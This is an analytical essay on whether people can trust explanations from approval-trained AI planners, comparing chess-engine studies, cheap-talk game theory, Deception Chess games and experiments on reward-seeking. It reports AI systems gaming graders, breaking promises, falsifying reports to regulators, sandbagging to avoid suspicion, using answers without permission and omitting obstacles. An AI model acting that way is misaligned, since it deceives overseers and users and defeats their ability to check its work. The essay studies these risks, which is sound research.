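The team changed the model's beliefs instead. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model puts the grader's preference above the users'. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI acting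 on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

They applied the test to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In conflicts over coding style, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

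They then tried the same thing with honesty. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

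In both cases the documents also taught the model that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. In one published example, the late version recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, and decided to make the commitment and break it. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

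To check the method, the team trained models to please one particular party, and the test mostly identified the right one. It also detected the difference in two models whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had led them to cheat on programming tests. In one of them, the shift towards the grader's preferred style grew from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was an automatic code scorer, so the study doesn't directly concern human approval. It is relevant to planners because it shows that a model can learn to work out what its judge rewards, as well as learning habits that its judge rewards. In the team's blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt mentions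 a grader that rewards even ones. The model answers 4. A model that works out what its judge rewards could adapt to a reviewer it had never encountered, while a habit carries over only to reviewers who like the same things.

### Newer models, and the case for rewarding honesty

Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of this behaviour from more recent models. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in their reasoning about what a grader would check. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of being graded, although its reasoning never mentioned this. An early version of Claude Mythos obtained the answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An engine trained like AlphaZero, by contrast,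 has nothing to gain by playing a weaker move to avoid suspicion.

The strongest reply to all this is that developers can reward honest reporting too, and the promise experiment supports it. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, about as often as before it had read any documents. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise 9% of the time, a lower rate than the early version ever reached. A model that follows its grader closely is very honest if the grader rewards honesty and can recognise it. Similar reasons may explain why InstructGPT made up less information after approval training and why accuracy rose in the repaired reading experiment. In both cases, the source text was available for checking.

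To reward honesty, a reviewer has to know what the honest report would have been. If a planner leaves out an obstacle and the reviewer never learns about it, the reviewer will probably score that report higher than one that mentions the obstacle.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given its programming agent, Codex. The company attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, including changes to how it grades the model during reinforcement learning. In November 2026, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the next models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

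## When the adviser's interests conflict with the reader's

A planner trained for approval is in partial conflict with its reviewers. Both do well when a good plan looks good, but the planner also does well when a poor plan looks good. The standard economic model of advice under partial conflict is *cheap talk*, in which messages don't directly affect either side's payoff and the listener can't check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model and gives an exact limit on how much a reader can learn from an adviser whose bias is known.

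### Asking for a budget

Imagine that a planner knows how much money a project needs, and a manager decides how much to grant, up to £10 million. Write the need as ω, a share of the maximum between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The manager wants the grant, a, to match the need. The planner wants it to be higher than the need by an amount b, its bias:

manager's loss = (a − ω)²

planner's loss = (a − ω − b)²

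With b = 0.05, the planner always wants £500,000 more than the project needs.

Two players who understand each other can't communicate in exact figures. If the manager believed them, a planner that needed £4 million would ask for £4.5 million. A manager who expected this would subtract £500,000, so the planner would ask for £5 million, and so on. Vaguer messages such as "small", "medium" and "large" can work, as long as the planner never gains by picking the wrong word. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing its own), the adviser divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Part of their existence proof was wrong, but the theorem is correct, and Kono and Kandori (2021) gave a correct proof in a corrigendum.

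The boundaries between intervals determine their lengths. A manager who knows only the interval will grant its midpoint. A planner whose need falls exactly on a boundary must like the two neighbouring grants equally, so its ideal grant (the boundary plus b) has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals that add up to 1, the lowest has length

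(1 − 2N(N − 1)b) / N

This has to be positive, so the manager can tell apart at most N messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

At b = 0.05 the expression comes to 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the limit. The cut-offs fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the manager grants £0.67 million, £3 million or £7.33 million. A planner that needs £1.2 million wants £1.7 million, but it says "small" because "medium" would bring £3 million, which is further from what it wants. At b = 0.25 the expression reaches 1 with only two messages. From that value up, the planner's messages convey no information, and the manager grants £5 million every time.

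The lowest interval is the shortest, so low requests are the most precise. An adviser known to want large sums is more believable when it asks for a small one.

With three messages, the manager's typical error is about £1.3 million, compared with £2.9 million with no advice. The conflict hurts the planner too. The planner's average loss is 0.018, but it would be 0.0025 if the planner could bind itself to tell the exact truth instead of exaggerating.

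### Why trained models may not play this way

The equilibrium assumes that each side knows the other's strategy and plays the best reply to it. Language models learn to write from human text and from rewards, and neither necessarily leads them to that equilibrium.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as advisers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model received the true state, its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent a short message. The reader was a statistical program fitted to pairs of messages and true states, so it interpreted each message according to the states that message usually accompanied. The table compares how much of the information about the state reached the reader, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages exclude one model that often broke the required format.

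| Bias b | Messages in the best equilibrium | Information conveyed in that equilibrium | Information conveyed by the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly reported the truth plus their bias rather than giving vague answers. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

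Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when told how many intervals it had. With that hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, though they may have recalled a textbook formula instead of deriving the intervals. The hint left the adviser worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The reader had already learned to subtract the bias, b, so an adviser that simply exaggerated lost only b². At a bias of 0.12, that loss is 0.014, compared with 0.050 for equilibrium play. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that their results don't show what these models would do where being vague would benefit the adviser.

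A person who took the reports at face value would have done almost exactly what the adviser wanted. This credulous reader would still have been better off than a sophisticated one in the best equilibrium, because steady exaggeration leaves more of the truth in a message than strategic vagueness does. At a bias of 0.12, the average squared error is 0.014 for the credulous reader and 0.035 for the sophisticated one.

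But these models got their bias only from a prompt, not from training. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an adviser that learns from reward alone. The adviser is a very simple program that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message in each possible state, and usually sends the message with the highest estimate. The reader always knows how the adviser currently behaves and makes the best response to it.

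Calvano and colleagues proved that, unless the bias is tiny, this adviser never settles on any of the equilibria. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, its behavior cycled. It used the same message, or one of a few, for all the highest states. In lower states, it learned to send messages that belonged to slightly higher states, the reader adjusted, and the adviser switched to higher messages again. Eventually it stopped using the lowest message except in random experiments. The reader then treated that message as uninformative and chose a middling action, which gave the adviser a reason to send it in middling states, and the cycle repeated. On average, both the adviser and the reader did better than in the best equilibrium.

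Even with no bias, the adviser didn't become perfectly candid. Every run in the main simulations achieved at least 98% of the possible benefit, but none achieved all of it. A reader who knows that the adviser sometimes experiments will discount its messages a little, and the adviser learns to exaggerate to compensate.

All this depends on the reader adapting faster than the adviser. Calvano and colleagues suspect that if the reader adapted more slowly, the messages would become more extreme and might eventually become meaningless. Standard RLHF is closer to this slow-reader case, because the reward model stays fixed while the planner trains against it.

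People also depart from the equilibrium. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews experiments in which human advisers revealed more than the theory predicts and readers trusted messages too much, even though they knew the adviser's incentives. So the formula is a poor guide to what a planner will say or what a reviewer will believe. It is more useful as a warning about the long run, because candour may not last if it depends on one side not having worked out its best reply yet.

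### An adviser who may be a friend or an enemy

The manager in the budget example knows the planner's bias, but someone reading an AI's plan usually doesn't know whether the AI is biased, or by how much.

Miller and colleagues, who also described the chess adviser that steers its user towards defeat, proposed studying an extreme version of this uncertainty. A player gets advice from an *oracle* that is far better at chess than the player or the opponent. The oracle's goal is for the player either to win or to lose, and the player knows the odds of each but not which goal it has. To see whether the advice influences the player, the experimenter would have them choose a move first and then let them only keep it or switch to one the oracle suggests.

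The main result would be how high the chance of a friendly oracle must be for its advice to be worth considering. Miller and colleagues say that a threshold of 40%, below which players would do best to ignore all advice, would be worse news than a threshold of 20%.

In their simplest example, a prize lies behind one of N doors, the oracle knows which, and the player may open one. A player who guesses has a 1/N chance of winning. A player who obeys wins whenever the oracle is friendly, so obeying is better if the chance of friendliness is above 1/N. With ten doors, it makes sense to follow an oracle that is 80% likely to be an enemy, because a guessing player has only a 10% chance and an enemy can't reduce that by much.

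Below the threshold, doing the opposite of what the oracle says doesn't work for long, because an enemy that anticipates this can recommend the right door just often enough to make its advice useless.

The same reasoning applies to any take-it-or-leave-it advice. If a friend's advice would gain the reader G and an enemy's would lose them L, compared with ignoring both, the reader should follow when

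chance of a friend > L / (G + L)

For the doors, G is 1 − 1/N and L is 1/N, which gives 1/N again. In a nearly lost chess position L is close to zero, so Miller and colleagues expect a desperate player to take advice even from someone who is probably an enemy. Following a bad plan can lose much more. If a good plan would gain £1 million and a sabotaged one would lose £9 million, the reader needs to be more than 90% sure that the adviser hasn't sabotaged the plan.

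### When a friend can prove it

An adviser can sometimes raise that chance through its own behaviour. In another of Miller and colleagues' games, the player has to open two doors, and the oracle suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing.

Here a friendly oracle can prove itself by suggesting the great prize first. The player opens the suggested door, trusts the second suggestion if the great prize was there, and ignores it otherwise. An enemy could win the player's trust this way too, but only by handing over the great prize, and it could then withhold only the small one. Game theorists call this a *separating equilibrium*, because the two types behave differently and the player can tell them apart.

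Suppose there are ten doors, two of which hide prizes of 100 and 10. A player with a friendly oracle gets 110. An enemy oracle suggests an empty door first, and the player then picks one of the other nine at random, for an average of about 12. A player who ignores the oracle from the start averages 22. If the oracle is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, a player who follows its first suggestion averages about 61.

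Miller and colleagues then add a trap behind one of the empty doors. It goes off only if the player opens that door second, and it does much more harm than the great prize does good. With the harm set at 1,000, an enemy faces these choices:

| Enemy's approach | Player's average total without the trap | Player's average total with the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest an empty door first and lose the player's trust | 12 | −99 |
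| Suggest the great prize first, then exploit the player's trust | 100 | −900 |

The enemy wants the player's total to be as low as possible. It would rather lose the player's trust than give away 100 to earn it, unless there is a trap that lets it take 1,000 later. The player therefore can't tell from finding the great prize behind the first door whether the adviser is a friend or an enemy. Miller and colleagues conclude that this game has no separating equilibrium, since an enemy would copy anything a friend could do to earn trust.

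That conclusion holds only if a trap opened first looks like an empty door. If the player can recognise the trap, a friendly oracle can suggest the trapped door first. The player gets nothing from it but is now safe, and the oracle can point to the great prize next. An enemy wouldn't copy this, because it would lose its only means of doing serious harm.

An adviser's good record is convincing only if an enemy would have had to give up too much to fake it. Fifty small jobs done well are weak evidence about a large one, because an enemy waiting to exploit the large job would have done the small ones well too. Advice that limits the damage the adviser could do later, such as advice to make a full backup before moving a company's records, is better evidence.

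Chess is more complicated than opening doors. A player can partly judge a move, so both kinds of oracle have to care about appearances. Perfect play often looks bizarre to people, so a friendly oracle may have to pass over the best move for one that the player can see is good. An enemy has to ration its good advice, because a player with a strong enough position can win without further help. (Miller and colleagues also suggest letting the two oracles argue in front of the player, a method known as debate that comes up later.)

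How well the player can check advice matters a great deal. If checking is quick and certain, an enemy can only waste the player's time. In one of the harder cases, the player designs a bridge, and the enemy suggests changes that look like improvements but introduce a hidden flaw.

### Two games of Deception Chess

Some chess players tried a version of this with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (2023), a forum post by the organiser, Zane, describes the first game, in which three people advised a weaker player against a computer. One adviser was honest and two were trying to make the player lose, but the player didn't know which was which. A second game followed with new people.

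| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated very roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | Very roughly 1500–1600 | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Computer opponent | Listed at 1600, probably 1200–1300 | Listed at 1400, probably lower |
| Result | Player won | Player lost |
| Player's verdict on the advisers | 70% sure that a deceiver was the honest one | Correct about both deceivers |

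The ratings for the first game are on the US Chess Federation's scale, where a gap of 700 points means the stronger player should score about 98%. That gap is large for two human players, but far smaller than the gap between a person and Stockfish.

In the first game, Zane was the honest adviser, and Aphyer and Adam were the deceivers. Aphyer planned to build trust with almost entirely honest advice and betray Alex later, much like the enemy in the game with the trap. He won Alex's trust easily, but the computer gave away pawns and collapsed after move 25, so Alex was winning before Aphyer had done any real damage. Aphyer thought he quite likely could have sabotaged Alex if the computer had held out for another 15 moves.

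Aphyer, the deceptive adviser, also helped Alex by accident. At move 21 Zane, the honest adviser, wanted to put the queen on an active square. Aphyer privately agreed that this was the best move, so he made up a worry that the queen might get trapped there, and Alex played something safer. When they checked the game with an engine afterwards, the danger turned out to be real. Aphyer had saved Alex from Zane's mistake and gained Alex's trust by doing so.

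Later, Zane recommended a pawn move that gave up material for a simple winning endgame. The others found it suspicious, so Alex chose another move, which also won. Zane wondered afterwards whether he should have kept quiet about good moves that looked suspicious. The friendly oracle in Miller and colleagues' paper has the same problem. Zane was wary of the solution because it is risky to help someone by being less than honest with them.

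Alex judged each suggestion on its merits and mostly didn't try to work out who was lying. He treated agreement among all three advisers as strong evidence and avoided positions that looked risky. As far as he could recall, he played only moves that at least one adviser had recommended. He found it much easier to judge moves than to think of them, and he could tell he was playing better than usual. He doubted this would work with a much larger gap in skill.

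The second game went the way he feared. Max couldn't follow lines of play more than a move or two deep, so the advisers had to argue from general principles. Conor, the honest adviser, struggled to make his reasons sound better than those of the deceivers, Blake and Henri. At move 22 Blake suggested taking a rook. Conor insisted this was a terrible blunder. Max, short of time, took the rook at once, and the computer captured his queen on the next move.

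Afterwards Max said he was sure Blake had been lying. He hadn't realised there were two deceivers, but once he knew, he named Henri with 90% confidence. So the player who lost had judged his advisers correctly, at least by the end, while the winner had misjudged his. A reader who can check the advice itself can get good results even after misjudging the advisers. Suspecting the right person doesn't help much if the reader can't tell which of that person's suggestions is bad.

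Two games can't settle much, and neither player faced the same computer without advice or with three honest advisers. Based on rough ratings, Alex would have scored only about 10% on his own, so the advice probably helped him, but the computer also played badly that day. Max was confused about chess notation and sometimes played a different move from the one his advisers meant. In the discussion afterwards, some people saw this as a flaw in the experiment, while others replied that anyone who relies on an expert AI will be confused in similar ways, so the confusion belongs in the test. Both views are reasonable, but nobody can say how much of Max's loss was due to deception without comparing it to a game with only honest advisers.

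Zane said the first result made him more hopeful, but he worried that an AI would get many more chances to deceive and might need only one human mistake. He never organised a third game. Miller and colleagues had earlier worried that developers who outsmart a chess oracle might think they could safely handle a much more powerful system.

### Deception, weakness and needless suspicion

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, ran many more games, with each AI system acting as both adviser and reader. In each position, four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed four candidate moves and then voted on which to play. They played against Stockfish, limited to a rating of 2200, about the level of a human master. Each version of the experiment had 20 games, all from the same 20 openings.

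The table gives the median advantage at the end of the game. The last column converts this advantage using Lichess's formula, described earlier, as a rough guide to what it means.

| Group | Median final advantage (centipawns) | Approximate winning chance |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +198 | 67% |
| One of the four weak but honest | +91 | 58% |
| One of the four the strongest deceiver | −284.5 | 26% |
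| Four honest agents, warned that one might be a deceiver | +46.5 | 54% |

A weak but honest member reduced the group's performance by 107 centipawns, and the strongest deceiver reduced it by more than four times as much. The researchers' statistical test found no significant difference between the group with the weak member and the fully honest group, but with 20 games it could easily have missed a real drop.

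This fits the earlier point about which mistakes survive. A weak adviser's bad suggestions are bad for many reasons, and many of them look bad to a competent listener, whereas a deceiver picks suggestions that are both harmful and easy to believe. An engine's errors are more like the weak adviser's.

Warning the agents that there might be a deceiver also reduced their advantage when there wasn't one. The drop was about 150 centipawns, more than the weak member caused. The difference from the unwarned group was statistically significant, but the test combined the final score with the quality of the moves and the amount of thinking before each vote, so it doesn't establish that the drop in the score alone was reliable.

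These results come from one model playing one game. The advisers and readers were also equally capable, while a person reading an AI's plan may be more like Max. Still, the harm that suspicion did in these results matches what happened when Alex turned down Zane's winning pawn move because it looked like something a deceiver would suggest. A conflict of interest can hurt readers by giving them a reason to refuse good advice. A player may not understand a move Stockfish suggests, but has no reason to suspect that Stockfish benefits if they lose.

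## Which conclusions carry over to approval-seeking planners

The difference in incentives between engines and planners suggests an argument against treating the chess research as a rehearsal for AI plans:

1. An engine's reward does not depend on its readers.
2. So training has not selected its errors for getting past them.
3. A planner's reward may depend on its readers.
4. So success in explaining engines does not show that people can trust a planner's explanation of its plan.

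The conclusion is only that the chess results can't establish that planners' explanations are trustworthy, though they may be. This is mostly sound, but the claims about engine errors and planners' rewards both need some revision.

### Engine errors in human blind spots

Human approval does not affect the reward behind Stockfish's or AlphaZero's moves, though this may not be true of the labels and commentary that chess sites add. An engine's error can still convince people if it is one they would also miss, even if training never favoured convincing errors.

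Strong engines still make serious errors. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of defending superhuman Go engines against opponents trained to exploit them: training the engine on hand-made positions, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of its network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

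People can see some of these errors. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) reports that at least 58% of the games it examined could be altered to give positions where ordinary players would do better than a leading engine. It also describes less obvious errors in famous Go problems, where the engine hardly considers the brilliant solution and its losing move looks reasonable to amateurs even after they have seen the answer.

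AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, which tended to remove mistakes that a copy of it could punish. Many of the mistakes that remain are too deep for a strong program to exploit, and a club player has little chance of seeing them. Someone who reviews engine moves unaided may therefore miss most of the bad ones, just as a reviewer may miss the flaws in an AI's plan.

Training didn't select engine errors for their ability to fool readers, but that doesn't help a reader who meets one. The effect of further training is a more useful difference. As an engine gets stronger, its errors become rarer, even if the remaining ones are harder to see. Approval training can keep raising approval while errors stay about as common, as Wen and colleagues found with their two small models.

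### Planners trained on outcomes

Developers now train some programming agents mainly on outcomes, such as whether their code passes tests, but they still often train models to write open-ended plans by judging the text. *PaperGym* (2026), a method for training models to write research plans, uses a list of criteria first to show the model what a good plan contains and then to reward finished plans that meet them.

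The grader in such training is usually another language model that reads the plans, and a planner can learn to fool it. In the research-plan experiment by Goel and colleagues, the training grader's scores kept rising after about 120 steps, but scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, began to diverge from them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have fooled the weaker grader. The team noticed the divergence because they had a stronger grader for comparison, and they used the version from step 100. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger grader and would need human experts instead.

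Even that earlier version had improved unevenly. Experts preferred its plans to the original model's overall, but judged them clearer to carry out in only 44% of comparisons and more feasible in only 36%.

Even when a planner is rewarded for outcomes, its reward can still depend on the reader's approval. Suppose a developer gives a planner a reward of 1 only when its finished work passes a set of tests, but a reviewer must approve each plan before work starts. One plan would pass the tests 80% of the time and would also delete some old records, which the tests don't cover. Reviewers approve it 40% of the time if the description mentions the deletion, for an average reward of 0.32, and 90% of the time if it doesn't, for an average reward of 0.72. Although the reward is based only on test results, the planner has an incentive to mislead the reviewer, because it earns nothing from a rejected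 plan.

A developer could avoid this by running every plan in training instead of asking people to judge it. But then the reward gives the planner no reason to make its plans clear. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a language model only for correct answers to school maths problems. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

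A planner whose reward didn't depend on readers would be much like a chess engine, and the research on explaining engines would be a good guide to it. The argument against relying on that research therefore applies to a planner only if at least part of its reward depends on readers. A reviewer usually can't tell from the plan whether it does, so developers would have to disclose how they trained the planner.

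### The reverse argument

One might also infer from the chess results that if people can't follow an engine that gains nothing by confusing them, they will do even worse with a planner that can gain approval by doing so.

This also assumes that, leaving the incentive aside, a plan is at least as hard to follow as an engine's move. Plans will often be easier to follow. A plan to move a company's records consists mostly of steps that people invented and have words for, whereas the reason for AlphaZero's bishop detour lay several moves ahead, in a pattern that even a grandmaster had missed. People can also follow engines to some extent, since the grandmasters and the students in the chess experiments both improved.

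The main objection is that engines aren't built to explain their moves, whereas developers can train a planner to write clearly and answer questions. A player who doubts Stockfish's choice can enter another move and see the refutation, but can't ask why Stockfish chose its move. A reviewer can ask a planner what happens if the backup fails, and can follow up if the answer is vague. Miller and colleagues intended their chess experiment to measure how much such questions help when the adviser may be hostile.

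Some training for clarity has worked. In the second part of their study, Kirchner and colleagues had a model write solutions for a much smaller model to check. They rewarded the model when the checker accepted a correct solution written in its "helpful" role or a wrong one written in its "sneaky" role. After each round they retrained the checker on the new solutions. By the end, the model solved many more problems than before training, and people could judge its helpful solutions about as well as its earlier ones. It still solved fewer problems than the model they had trained for correctness alone.

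Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of this loss of accuracy by using separate models to solve problems and to explain the solutions, which makes their system more like an engine with an explainer attached. The solver is trained first and then stays fixed. The second model, the translator, rewrites each solution for a weaker model to check, and loses reward if it changes the answer. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own. A single model trained in roughly Kirchner's way was right 22.3% of the time, but it couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap.

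The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, whether or not that answer was right. Kim and Lee penalised it for making wrong answers unusually persuasive, which they could do only because they had an answer key. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

So the pessimistic argument does not hold in general. Developers can make an AI's account easier to check, at least in school maths, where they can mark the answers, but they need to reward something better than the reader's sense of understanding.

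In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave about 100 online workers practice puzzles on two chess tactics, forks and pins. When someone made a mistake, the program recommended the best move. One group also got a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". A second group got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got none.

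On later puzzles without help, the group that had read useful explanations averaged 0.129 on a score that rewards speed and few mistakes, compared with 0.102 for the group given empty explanations and 0.110 for the group given none. The groups' ratings of the assistant and its explanations didn't differ significantly, so a developer who trained an explainer on those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the useful explanations to the empty ones. The researchers wrote both kinds, so this can happen without anyone trying to fool the readers. However, the groups were small, the team excluded nearly half of the test attempts as incomplete or careless, and the group given useful explanations didn't do significantly better than the group given none.

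### What carries over

Findings about readers carry over better than findings about explainers, because a person can take in only so much, whoever is explaining. When Cui and colleagues included six replies at each of the opponent's turns, the full tree of moves for some puzzles was too long for o3 to read. A written description avoids this problem by leaving moves out. A six-month project can go wrong in more ways than a chess puzzle, so even an honest account of the plan will omit most of them.

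Incentives affect which possibilities a summary omits. When o3 described Stockfish's moves, the experiment gave it no reward for hiding an opponent's awkward reply. If reviewers prefer short, confident plans, approval training will favour leaving out possibilities that would worry them. Chess can therefore help to estimate how much a summary loses, but a planner's omissions may be biased in the plan's favour.

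The methods for measuring understanding should carry over too. Researchers could ask a reviewer what the planner will do if the backup fails on the second day, then run the planner in a simulation of that failure. This would replace having readers play on from a chess position. If the prediction is right, the reviewer has understood that part of the plan. The test doesn't require an equivalent of Stockfish to evaluate plans, because nobody has to know whether the planner's response is good.

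Knowing what an AI will do is different from knowing that it is right. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had language models explain their moves in 200 endgame puzzles, then removed mentions of the moves and asked a model to guess them from the position and the remaining text. GPT-4.1-mini guessed the explained move 38–40% of the time, but the correct move only 6–9%. It had written those explanations itself, so it may have preferred the same moves again. Two other models guessed the explained move 6–10% of the time.

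Parfenova's other tests are more informative. In one, a language model ranked all the legal moves after reading a plausible explanation that belonged to a different puzzle. For two of the three styles of explanation, the model put the correct move in its top three 16 to 18 percentage points less often than when it saw only the position, even though the study didn't reward anyone for winning approval. In rook endings, explanations that used the standard vocabulary made the chosen move easier to guess (52% against 40%), but those moves were correct slightly less often (9% against 14%).

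### What a reviewer's acceptance is worth

The link between a convincing explanation and a sound plan does not carry over. Bayes' theorem shows how much the link can weaken when wrong plans become more convincing:

chance that an accepted plan is sound = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × f)

Here, s is the share of all plans that are sound, a is the share of sound plans that reviewers accept, and f is the false positive rate.

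If half of 200 plans are sound and reviewers accept 80% of the sound ones, they accept 80 sound plans. On one of their reading tasks, Wen and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 41.0% before training and 65.1% after. At those rates, reviewers would also accept 41 unsound plans before training, so an accepted plan would have a 66% chance of being sound. After training, they would accept about 65 unsound plans, and the chance would fall to 55%.

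| Share of plans that are sound | Chance that an accepted plan is sound, at a 41.0% false positive rate | At a 65.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% |
| 80% | 89% | 83% |

When half of the plans are sound, an accepted plan had a 66% chance of being sound before training and has only a 55% chance afterwards. Rejection is also less informative after training, because a rejected plan's chance of being sound rises from 25% to 36%.

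These figures are illustrative, since the 80% is an assumption and the false positive rates come from one of the reading experiments whose training Chandna and his co-authors criticised. Approval training might also make sound plans more convincing, but that can't fully make up for the loss here. Even if reviewers accepted every sound plan, an accepted plan would have only a 61% chance of being sound.

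Training could also produce better plans. In the critics' repaired version of the reading experiment, the model's accuracy rose to 72%. If 72% of plans were sound and the false positive rate were still 65.1%, an accepted plan would have a 76% chance of being sound, up from 66% before training. But the reviewer's approval would add only four percentage points to the 72% chance that any plan from this planner was sound.

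Players trust Stockfish's moves because it wins, and they would still trust them even if every explanation of those moves were bad, though good explanations do help people learn from the engine. A new planner for work that nobody can test has no comparable record of success, so people deciding whether to trust it have to rely much more on its explanation.

### Two differences at once

Unlike chess and Go engines, the planners are trained for human approval. The two also differ in how easily a reader, or someone the reader can ask, can find out whether the advice was good. The table sorts the evidence by both differences.

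| | Advice is fairly easy to check | Advice is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward does not depend on the reader's response | Experiments with chess and Go engines; Wen and colleagues' models trained only to be right; Kirchner and colleagues' model trained only to be right | Very little |
| Reward depends on the reader's response | Wen and colleagues' approval-trained models; Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky model | Goel and colleagues' research planner; planners trained on approval of open-ended work |

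The sorting is rough. For instance, the human deceivers in Deception Chess belong at the bottom left, although their aim came from instructions, not training. The advice was also hard for Max to check, but would not have been for a stronger player.

An engine is in the top left of the table and an open-ended planner is in the bottom right, so they differ in both incentive and difficulty of checking. If people were worse at judging planners' advice than engines' advice, we couldn't tell which difference caused it.

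Comparisons within a row or column are more useful, such as Wen and colleagues' comparison of two rewards, described earlier. Kirchner and colleagues' work allows a comparison between checkers of different sizes. They rewarded some models only for convincing a checker, not for being right. Against a checker trained with a thousandth of the model's computing power, this training could push accuracy below 20%, and the checker needed several rounds of retraining before it could withstand the attack. A checker ten times larger withstood it after its first retraining, at least for as long as the team continued the attack. The same incentive therefore did much less damage when the checker was better, although both checkers were language models rather than people.

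Evidence about advice that is hard to check is scarcer, because somebody has to do the work to find out whether it was good. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas from human experts or from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The projects averaged about 100 hours each, and other experts then reviewed them without knowing where the ideas came from.

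| Source of ideas | Expected effectiveness, judged from the idea (out of 10) | Effectiveness after the work (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human experts | 4.83 | 4.78 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, although the final scores of the two groups didn't differ significantly. On most measures, scores given before the ideas were carried out only weakly predicted scores given afterward. Reviewers who read only the proposals had therefore overrated the AI's ideas in particular. But Si and colleagues did not vary how the AI was trained. Approval training may have made its ideas sound better than they were, or the model may just have been good at writing proposals and poor at foreseeing what would fail. The study belongs on the right of the table, but we can't determine its row without knowing which explanation is correct.

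### The missing experiment

A chess experiment could separate the two differences. Researchers would give three copies of one language model the same positions and Stockfish analysis. They would reward one copy for describing the analysis accurately, another for readers' approval of its advice, and the third for how well readers later play in new positions. Only half the readers in each group would be able to check the advice with Stockfish.

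In half of the positions, the copies would have to discuss a tempting move that loses. Otherwise there would be too few bad recommendations for readers to accept by mistake. During training, reviewers would have to give approval without seeing Stockfish's verdict, as reviewers of an open-ended plan do. The researchers would keep the verdict so they could measure the false positive rate, even in groups where nobody else could check.

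The test need not be very large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 41% to 65%, it would need about 65 judgements of bad moves in each group. Detecting a 10-point rise would require nearly 400 per group. Both numbers would be somewhat larger if each reader judged several moves.

No published study appears to have done this with human readers. Kirchner and colleagues came closest, by having one model play both a helpful and a sneaky role and asking people to judge its solutions. But in the helpful role, the model was rewarded for being right as well as convincing. The problems were also school maths, and the results on how people judged the sneaky solutions come from a pilot that the team calls potentially flawed.

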